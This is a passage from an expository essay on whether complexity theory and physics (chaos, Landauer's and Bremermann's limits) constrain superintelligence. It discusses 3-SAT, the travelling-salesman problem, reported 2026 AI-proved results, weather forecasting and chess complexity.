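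(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and …

where each bracket contains three variables or their negations. Their exponential-time hypothesis was that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Computer scientists used the hypothesis for decades to argue that known algorithms were close to the best possible.

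It is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a research version of Claude found a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI independently found another. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))).

The exponent is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT doesn't require exponential search.

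OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help anyone who has a formula to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates that it behaves no differently from trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers. These solvers guess the values of variables one by one, and when they reach a contradiction, they record its cause as a new clause so that they don't repeat the mistake. They can take exponential time on some formulas, but engineers routinely use them on formulas with millions of variables.

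### Thirty cities

The travelling-salesman problem, which the October algorithms did not speed up, has the same gap between worst cases and ordinary ones. With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 different tours, because the starting point and direction don't matter. For thirty cities that is about 4.4 × 10³⁰ tours. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need about 140 trillion years to check them all.

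Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. Suppose a salesman has left home, visited Paris, Rome and Vienna in some order, and finished in Vienna. The rest of the trip doesn't depend on whether Paris or Rome came first, so he needs to remember only the shorter of the two routes. In general, let *C*(*S*, *j*) be the length of the shortest route that starts at home, visits every city in the set *S* once and ends at city *j*. Then

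*C*(*S*, *j*) = min over *i* of [*C*(*S* without *j*, *i*) + *d*(*i*, *j*)],

where *i* runs through the other cities in *S* and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance from *i* to *j*. The computer starts with sets of one city and works up to the full set, then adds the last leg home.

There are about *n*2ⁿ combinations of a set and a final city, and each takes at most *n* comparisons, so the total is about *n*²2ⁿ. For thirty cities this is roughly 10¹² steps, or sixteen minutes at a billion steps a second. The algorithm does not examine most of the 4.4 × 10³⁰ tours individually.

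Step 4 of the exponential-search argument is correct for Held and Karp's method. Sixty cities would take about 130,000 years on the same computer, and a computer a million times faster could handle only 48 cities in the original sixteen minutes. No known algorithm has a substantially better guarantee for every possible set of distances.

Yet other methods regularly solve much larger problems. They first give each pair of cities a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses that leg and 0 means that it doesn't. The numbers at each city must add up to 2, since a tour enters and leaves it once. A computer can quickly find the numbers that minimise the total length. The result may include half-legs or several separate loops, so it usually isn't a tour, but no tour can be shorter, so its length is a lower bound. The solver then adds a condition that every tour satisfies and the current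 numbers violate, and minimises again. Each round tends to raise the bound. If progress stalls, the solver picks a leg and treats the tours with and without it as separate cases. Once the bound reaches the length of a tour the solver has already found, that tour is provably the shortest.

In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used a solver of this kind, Concorde, to find the shortest tour of 85,900 points from a computer-chip design. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

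The problem is still NP-hard, and an opponent can exploit that. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed 200-city maps on which Concorde needs several days, over a million times longer than on ordinary maps of that size. A delivery company's map usually isn't designed to be hard, so its routing problems tend to be easier to solve.

Language models can now help with practical NP-hard problems. MIPLIB is a library of optimisation problems, many from industry, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. This type of problem is NP-hard in general. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026), the OpenAI model proved which answers were best for three open problems in the library in 11 to 34 minutes. One of those answers was found in 2019 after 11 hours of conventional computing, but nobody could show then that it was the best.

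### Settling for a good tour

A salesman may not need the shortest tour. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and, independently, Anatoliy Serdyukov found a polynomial-time method that always gives a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third.

The method starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour also leaves a connected network. Next it pairs up the cities that have an odd number of roads and joins each pair with an extra road, keeping the total length of the extra roads as short as possible. That total is at most half the length of the best tour, since a tour of those cities alternates between two possible pairings and the shorter one can't exceed half the total. Every city now has an even number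 of roads, so a round trip can use each road exactly once. The salesman follows it and skips any city he has already visited.

Researchers took 44 years to improve on the guarantee of a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. According to Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and a colleague then lowered the factor by 1/10³⁶. On a tour as long as the equator, this improves the guarantee by much less than the width of a proton. But the guarantee covers the worst possible map, and on typical maps good programs find tours within a few per cent of the shortest.

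Without the assumption about detours, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP. If the distance between unconnected airports in the airline example were more than a million times *n* instead of 2, a method that always came within a factor of a million of the shortest tour would have to avoid every unconnected pair whenever possible. It would therefore answer the airline's NP-complete question. So approximation makes some NP-hard problems much easier but leaves others as hard as before.

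### Gwern and Aaronson

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern disputes the exponential-search argument. Gwern argues that inferring from complexity theory that machines will be weak requires several assumptions, and that the inference fails if any one of them is false. It assumes that the machine faces worst-case inputs, needs exact answers, can't obtain more computing power, and can't replace a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. For example, a company that can't find the perfect delivery routes may save more by moving its warehouse.

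Gwern also objects that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two algorithms can belong to the same class even though one is thousands of times faster. Martin Grötschel estimated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The problem was in P throughout, so its complexity class reflected none of this progress.

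Gwern imagines two roundworms debating whether anything could be much more intelligent than a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion, or 285 million times as many. If thinking were exhaustive search through yes-or-no choices, the extra neurons would let a person consider only 28 more choices than a worm. People can do much more than that, so either they are solving different problems from the ones in the theorems or they are using much better methods than exhaustive search.

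Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) holds that the difference between polynomial and exponential matters as much to philosophy as the difference between computable and uncomputable. Raye recommends it as the best essay on complexity limits "as philosophical constraints rather than engineering details", so it might seem to belong on the other side. One of its examples is a table that lists a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to five minutes. The table is finite, so in principle a computer could pass for a person just by looking up replies. But even if the conversation is limited to 3,000 letters and spaces, there are more than 10^4,000 possible texts, and the table would not fit in the universe. A sceptic who says that no computer could ever hold such a conversation must therefore be making a claim about efficiency.

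Aaronson makes a similar point about knowledge. The phrase "the smallest prime larger than the largest prime we know" specifies one number, but nobody knows which number it is, because nobody has a fast enough way to write down its digits. If he is right, intelligence is largely a matter of getting results in few steps. Complexity theory would then be central to the study of minds, and a proof against superintelligence would probably have to be about resources, but his argument doesn't supply such a proof. A human brain can't run exponential searches either, so whatever lets people plan and invent must work efficiently on the problems they meet, and P ≠ NP gives no reason to think that people have found the most efficient methods.

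### Diminishing returns

Gwern's points rebut an argument that machines will be weak, but they don't show that machines will be powerful. The most serious reply is based on experience instead of the theorems, and holds that each improvement takes more effort than the last. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used similar reasoning in 2014 to argue that an AI redesigning itself might slow down instead of accelerating.

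In a toy model, raising a machine's ability from level *k* to level *k* + 1 takes 2ᵏ units of research, and a machine at level *k* does *k* units a day. The step from level 10 takes 102 days, and the step from level 20 takes over 140 years. If the machine's research speed instead doubles with each level, every step takes the same time. Whether progress stalls depends on whether the research needed for each step grows faster than the machine's research speed, and P ≠ NP doesn't determine either growth rate.

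There is some evidence that technical progress takes steeply increasing effort. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is a good reason to doubt that greater intelligence would automatically bring explosive progress. But chip makers kept finding the researchers, and the number of transistors on a chip rose from a few thousand to many billions. The increasing effort limits how quickly a machine could pull ahead and may at some point make further progress too expensive, but it doesn't show that this point is near the human level.

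Critics of Gwern can also point to problems in which typical inputs are hard and an almost correct answer is useless. Breaking a good cipher is an example, since a key that is 99% correct usually decrypts nothing. Such problems exist because people design them to be hard, and people can't solve them either.

### Methods that AI proved impossible

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the main questions about what efficient algorithms can do. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release, and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

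One October result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each object gets one of *k* labels and each rule links two objects, so that the label of one fixes the label of the other. If all the rules can hold together, finding the labels is easy. An algorithm can pick a label for one object, follow the rules to label the rest, and start again with a different label if it reaches a contradiction. The conjecture addresses cases where a few rules have to fail. It states that, if there are enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can, and likewise for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

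This puzzle matters because many approximation problems depend on it. Suppose a school wants to divide its pupils into two classes that separate as many pairs of troublemakers as possible. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that, on average, separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division does. We now know that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the same holds for a whole range of problems, where even slightly beating a standard technique is NP-hard. The guarantee again covers the worst case, so the proof does not rule out a program that finds the best division for an actual school.

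On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture of 1979 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, or matrix. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. To find its determinant, multiply each number in the top row by a difference between two products from the rows below, such as 45 − 48 for the 1, and combine the results with alternating signs:

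1 × (45 − 48) − 2 × (36 − 42) + 3 × (32 − 35) = 0.

The permanent is the same expression with every minus sign changed to a plus, which gives 450. If the matrix has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but the new proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Anthropic's lower bound for an *n* × *n* matrix is 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c* > 0, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI's bound, which came out later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is a little weaker. Anthropic's bound equals *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)), so it outgrows every fixed power of *n*, but very slowly. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were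 to base 2, the exponent for a million-by-million matrix would be only 2.7. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number of operations actually needed could lie almost anywhere between the two.

The proofs also leave open whether a computer could do better by working on the individual bits of the numbers, with operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, for this reason, the result doesn't give a technique for proving that P ≠ NP.

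### Methods that AI supplied

Multiplying matrices is the main work in training or running a neural network. The school method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be divided into quarters, and those quarters divided again. Saving one multiplication in eight at every level reduces the total to about *n*^2.807. Later researchers gradually reduced the exponent to 2.371339 by 2024, and a Google DeepMind system reduced it to 2.371177 in August 2026.

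In October OpenAI released a method that lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved in November that this is the best possible exponent for methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which need at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2. As with the permanent, nobody has proved a matching bound for methods that work on individual bits.

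This is a rare case where we know both the best that people had achieved and the best that any arithmetic method can achieve. The two exponents differed by about 0.12, and neither OpenAI's model nor a superintelligence can beat 2.25. If mathematicians could prove bounds this tight for most of science, engineering and politics, they would have a real argument against superintelligence. But this bound covers only one operation, and it doesn't limit how fast a computer performs each multiplication or what people use the resulting neural networks for.

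The other major algorithm is for linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources when costs and limits add up. A bakery with limited flour and oven time might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to bake. Linear programming was already known to be in P. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the number of steps need not exceed a polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and the number of bits needed to write down the data. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's method may need more arithmetic operations if the same problem has longer numbers in it. If the baker recorded prices to more decimal places, the method might need more operations, and each operation might take longer.

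A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Stephen Smale included finding one in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists the discovery of such an algorithm among OpenAI's results of 24 November.

On the same day, OpenAI proved a limit on the simplex method, which companies have used for linear programming since the 1940s. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. OpenAI showed that on some of these solids even the shortest path between two corners has more than polynomially many edges, so the textbook simplex method can't run in polynomial time. Huiberts doubts that this matters much in practice. The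 smallest solid in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real programs differ from the textbook method, for instance by slightly changing the numbers. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version with such changes runs in polynomial time.

### What an answer would change

Experts disagree about how soon anyone will settle P versus NP. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the exponential-time hypothesis failed, and rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The next day, he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off (Basu and Sabin, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026).

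If P = NP and somebody found a fast algorithm, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. It could also find the best schedules, routes and designs wherever it can check them quickly. Much of today's encryption would fail, and computers could exceed human ability by more than most people suppose. But Fortnow says that AI already provides many of the benefits he once expected from P = NP, and that apart from codebreaking he is running out of practical problems that still need it.

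A proof that P = NP might provide none of this. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but it is faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps only when *n* is above 996, and at that size both need about 10³⁰⁰ steps. A proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. In that case, a method Leonid Levin described in 1973 would already run in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more of the time, and checks every answer they produce. If some program solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, Levin's method also finds the solutions in polynomial time, but it is slower by a factor of about 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of that program in bits. For a program of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the factor is roughly 10³⁰¹.

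A proof that P ≠ NP would be one of the great results of mathematics, but it would change less in practice, because nearly everyone already works on that assumption. It would show that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. It wouldn't by itself establish the slightly stronger assumption behind the theorem about Dr Ingenia, or prove that any cipher is secure. It would also leave open how well a machine can do on the cases people care about. Fortnow remarks that solvers and neural networks could work perfectly well on those even if P ≠ NP.

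## Limits set by physics: chaotic systems and the energy cost of computing

Complexity theory is about the number of steps a computation takes. Physics sets other limits. Measurements of the world are never exact, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict some events, and computing takes matter and energy, which limits how much any machine can compute. These limits apply to people too, so they count against superintelligence only if they are close to what people can already do.

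### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the exact state of everything at one instant. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. Its knowledge would have to be exact because some systems, called chaotic, follow fixed rules but magnify tiny differences in their starting state exponentially.

Suppose we measure the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error δ. After a time *t*, the error in our forecast is about δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error we can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when δe^(λ*T*) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

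*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double at each step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Someone who measures to the nearest millimetre and can tolerate an error of a metre can forecast about ten steps ahead. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten more steps.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) applies this to a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9 and repeat. Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65 and 0.8225. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast lasts 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extends it to 74 steps. With an error as small as the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the forecast lasts only about three times the original 49 steps.

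The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly more capable than people, because the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future. This conclusion goes far beyond the example. The calculation shows that precise measurement adds little to forecasts of a chaotic system, but engineers designing a bridge or a vaccine mostly don't need long-range forecasts of such systems. The paper also concedes that small leads can be valuable. For example, a program that predicts share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading.

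### Pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023) draw a more careful conclusion in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. They use "superintelligence" to mean a mind whose intelligence and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. This is much more than the usual definition requires, but any limit on such a mind also applies to less capable ones.

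Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can have little headroom for two reasons. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others have a "low ceiling", meaning they are so hard that no intelligence could do them well. They argue that forecasting a chaotic system far ahead is a task of the second kind, but they have no doubt that many other tasks have plenty of headroom.

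Their main example is an idealised pinball table, which Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses in detail. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each of radius *R*, with gaps of length *L* between them. The calculation compares two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

1. The balls hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different places, where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
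2. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart.

If *R* is 2 cm and *L* is 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

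Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows the position of an 80-gram steel ball rolling at a metre a second to be measured to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than the atomic precision Heninger gives as the limit. But the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so this correction adds only about ten. A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would already be enough to predict about six. The limit on prediction is therefore low even under generous assumptions about what a machine could measure.

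The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. No one can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also suspect that the human brain is partly chaotic. If so, people would be harder to manipulate, because a machine couldn't always predict their responses. Copying a brain in software would also be harder, since a neuron that amplifies microscopic disturbances can't be modeled both simply and accurately. Landgrebe and Smith rely on similar features of complex systems. But advertisers influence people without being able to predict what any one customer will do, and Heninger and Johnson treat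 copying a brain only as an upper bound on how difficult AGI might be.

### Steering instead of forecasting

The arithmetic about the disks is correct, but it doesn't limit a pinball player's score, because good players don't predict twelve bounces ahead. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table. In the discussion of his essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one reviewer quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

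Heninger is wrong to claim that nobody can plan to perform consistently well without predicting what will happen. If you can correct errors as they arise, you need a forecast only for the time between one correction and the next. Balancing a broom on your palm is an example. A broom isn't chaotic, but its lean grows exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system, doubling about every fifth of a second. A 1.2-metre broom released a thousandth of a degree from vertical falls in about three seconds. Yet with practice you can keep it up for minutes, because you correct each small error before it becomes a large one.

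Fast corrections can therefore make up for poor forecasts, and machines can react much faster than people. One commenter cites fusion reactors, in which high-speed control systems confine a very hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Some systems can even be stabilized without measurements. For example, a pendulum will stay upright if its pivot vibrates up and down quickly enough.

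Sensitivity to small changes can also help a controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later, but someone has to be able to deliver that push. Nobody can steer a hurricane today, however good the forecast, though people can still avoid much of the damage by evacuating a town or by not subsidising houses on the coast. A commenter in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another LessWrong discussion, describes intelligence as making intended outcomes more likely, not just predicting what will happen.

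Another commenter defends Heninger by pointing out that a machine can't extract more precision from its data than the data contain. If all the medical studies of some food are imprecise, reading every one will only partly reduce the uncertainty. This limit is real, but it depends on the instruments available. For example, a robot with a high-speed camera can predict a coin toss much better than a person watching it can.

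*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* applies a test like the one suggested by the parody about supersized machines. The argument being tested is that planning requires prediction, chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and superintelligence is therefore impossible. If we replace "superintelligence" with "humans", the argument works just as well, yet humans exist. A defender could answer that people have already found nearly all the regularities that are useful for planning, and that only chaos is left. Chaos theory doesn't support that claim, which would also imply that human science is nearly finished.

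### Weather forecasts

Weather is a good place to look for limits on prediction because it is the best-known chaotic system and forecasters measure their errors every day. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), the limit may be stricter than the formula for *T* suggests. If λ is fixed, we can make the horizon as long as we like by making the error δ small enough. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that λ gets larger at smaller scales. Errors in the position of a storm system double in about three days, while errors in a single cloud double faster, and those in the eddies within it faster still.

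Palmer illustrates the effect with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts seven days ahead. If halving the size of the boxes reveals errors that grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on. Even with infinitely many halvings the horizon is

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

As Palmer acknowledged, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow behave like this. Estimates of the horizon also vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists earlier results of about 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes, more than 20 for the tropics and about 23 for the average of many forecasts.

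Their own experiment challenges the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases with longer fits, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

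Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), reports similar gains from adjusting GraphCast itself while leaving the starting conditions unchanged.

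Palmer also warns that an AI model may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Physics-based models reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, but in one test Pangu-Weather did not. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the model. They think small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz supposed. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but no one knows how to forecast a month ahead in this detail.

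AI has meanwhile made forecasts much better at ranges well within the limit. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and nearly 5,000 historical storms, predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. Gaining that extra day would have taken roughly a decade at the previous rate of progress. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for a storm.

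The company's figures have a good deal of outside support. *Nature* published the results in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, 2026), together with the referees' reports. One referee had independently checked the model's live forecasts and found that they predicted storm intensity better than existing models did. The referee also noted that the first draft contained little evidence for forecasts beyond five days, and thought it unlikely that the model had reached the intrinsic limit of predictability. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the underlying method predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, though it still had weaknesses in predicting intensity.

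Human experts are also behind, at least in predicting where storms will go. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by September, DeepMind's model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's track forecasts for the year in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who also co-authored the *Nature* paper.

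AI models' advantage doesn't extend to all weather. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* ("Have AI weather models overtaken supercomputer forecasts?"), cites a study from May in which a physics-based model consistently forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model. Such events are rare or absent in the data AI models learn from. AI forecasts also usually start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based model helped to produce.

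Even if the two-week limit on forecasts is real, an extra day of warning within it matters. Lapointe (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* that in 2025 DeepMind's model helped the Hurricane Center predict Hurricane Melissa's landfall in Jamaica five days ahead with about 80% confidence. Palmer explains that relief agencies now send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster if its probability passes a threshold set in advance.

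### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The other physical limits concern computing itself. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 holds 0 after someone erases it, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow disorder to fall overall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the cell loses. They gain it as heat, of at least

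*E* = *kT* ln 2

for each bit. Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's minimum of about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, that is enough energy to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

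It is much harder to say how much computing a brain does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Several of the methods he considered produced estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, a ten-thousandfold range.

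Simulating a brain in detail would take far more computing. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that doing so in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if the program tracked only when neurons fire, and about 10²⁵ if it also tracked the brain's chemistry. The second figure is more than a thousand times the number of bit erasures that 20 watts could power each second. It measures the computing needed to imitate a brain's chemistry on a digital computer, which can be much more than the useful computing the brain does.

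A multiplication on an ordinary chip erases very roughly a thousand bits, so at Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, 20 watts would power about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is 7,000 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain. If the brain needs only 10¹³ operations a second, the ratio is 700,000, and if it needs 10¹⁷, the ratio is 70. If it needs 10²¹, 20 watts would not be enough for such a chip to match it.

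But a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as five million brains. Today's chips also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. Assuming again a thousand erasures per operation, that is over 200,000 times the minimum.

Landauer's minimum may not be a final limit, because it applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough of a record to run each step backwards. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* mentions this as a way to reduce heat. Nobody has built a large practical computer of this kind, and such machines would tend to need more memory or run more slowly.

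### Bremermann's limit and the speed of light

A computer that erased nothing would still face a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can pass through at most about *E*/*h* clearly different states a second, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The most energy that a mass *m* can supply is *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined these facts to argue that no computer can process more than

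*mc*²/*h*

bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram.

This is about 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but no one should expect to get near it. A one-kilogram computer running at this limit would have to turn all its matter into energy, as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases, and somehow keep control of it.

Bremermann's limit matters more for exhaustive search than for brains. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit since the Earth formed, would have processed about 10⁹² bits, too few to try every setting of a lock with 310 on-off switches. No improvement in hardware will make exhaustive search feasible for problems of that size, so any intelligence needs a better method.

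The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a chip that takes three billion steps a second can send a signal at most 10 centimetres in one step. In a computer spread around the world, a message from the far side would take at least 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light. A signal at that speed takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does, if signal delays were the only limit.

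### Computing capacity and intelligence

On most estimates, the physical limits on computing are therefore far above what the brain does, and on the least favourable estimates a machine could make up the difference by using more electricity. This removes one possible argument against superintelligence. It doesn't show how intelligent a machine could be, because a count of operations doesn't measure what they achieve.

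An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, but elephants are not thought to be three times as intelligent. In 2022, a single H100 had as much computing power as a human brain by Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody had software that could make it match a person. More computing power may also help very little when the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as in Held and Karp's method for the travelling-salesman problem.

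Sometimes much less computing gives a better result. Lee reports that the US weather agency's new AI model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts storm intensity better than specialised models do, using data about a hundred times coarser than theirs. According to Google DeepMind, scientists don't yet fully understand how it does this.

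## Chess and Go: superhuman play without perfect play

A record of chess games can show how far a machine can get ahead of people, which a count of operations can't. People have had no realistic chance against the best programs for about twenty years, even though no program plays chess perfectly and no practical algorithm could do so on boards of every size.

### Chess on larger boards

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an *n* × *n* board, with more pieces on larger boards. According to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022), they asked whether White can force a win from a given position. They proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in exponential time and that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those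 problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so *n* × *n* chess has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

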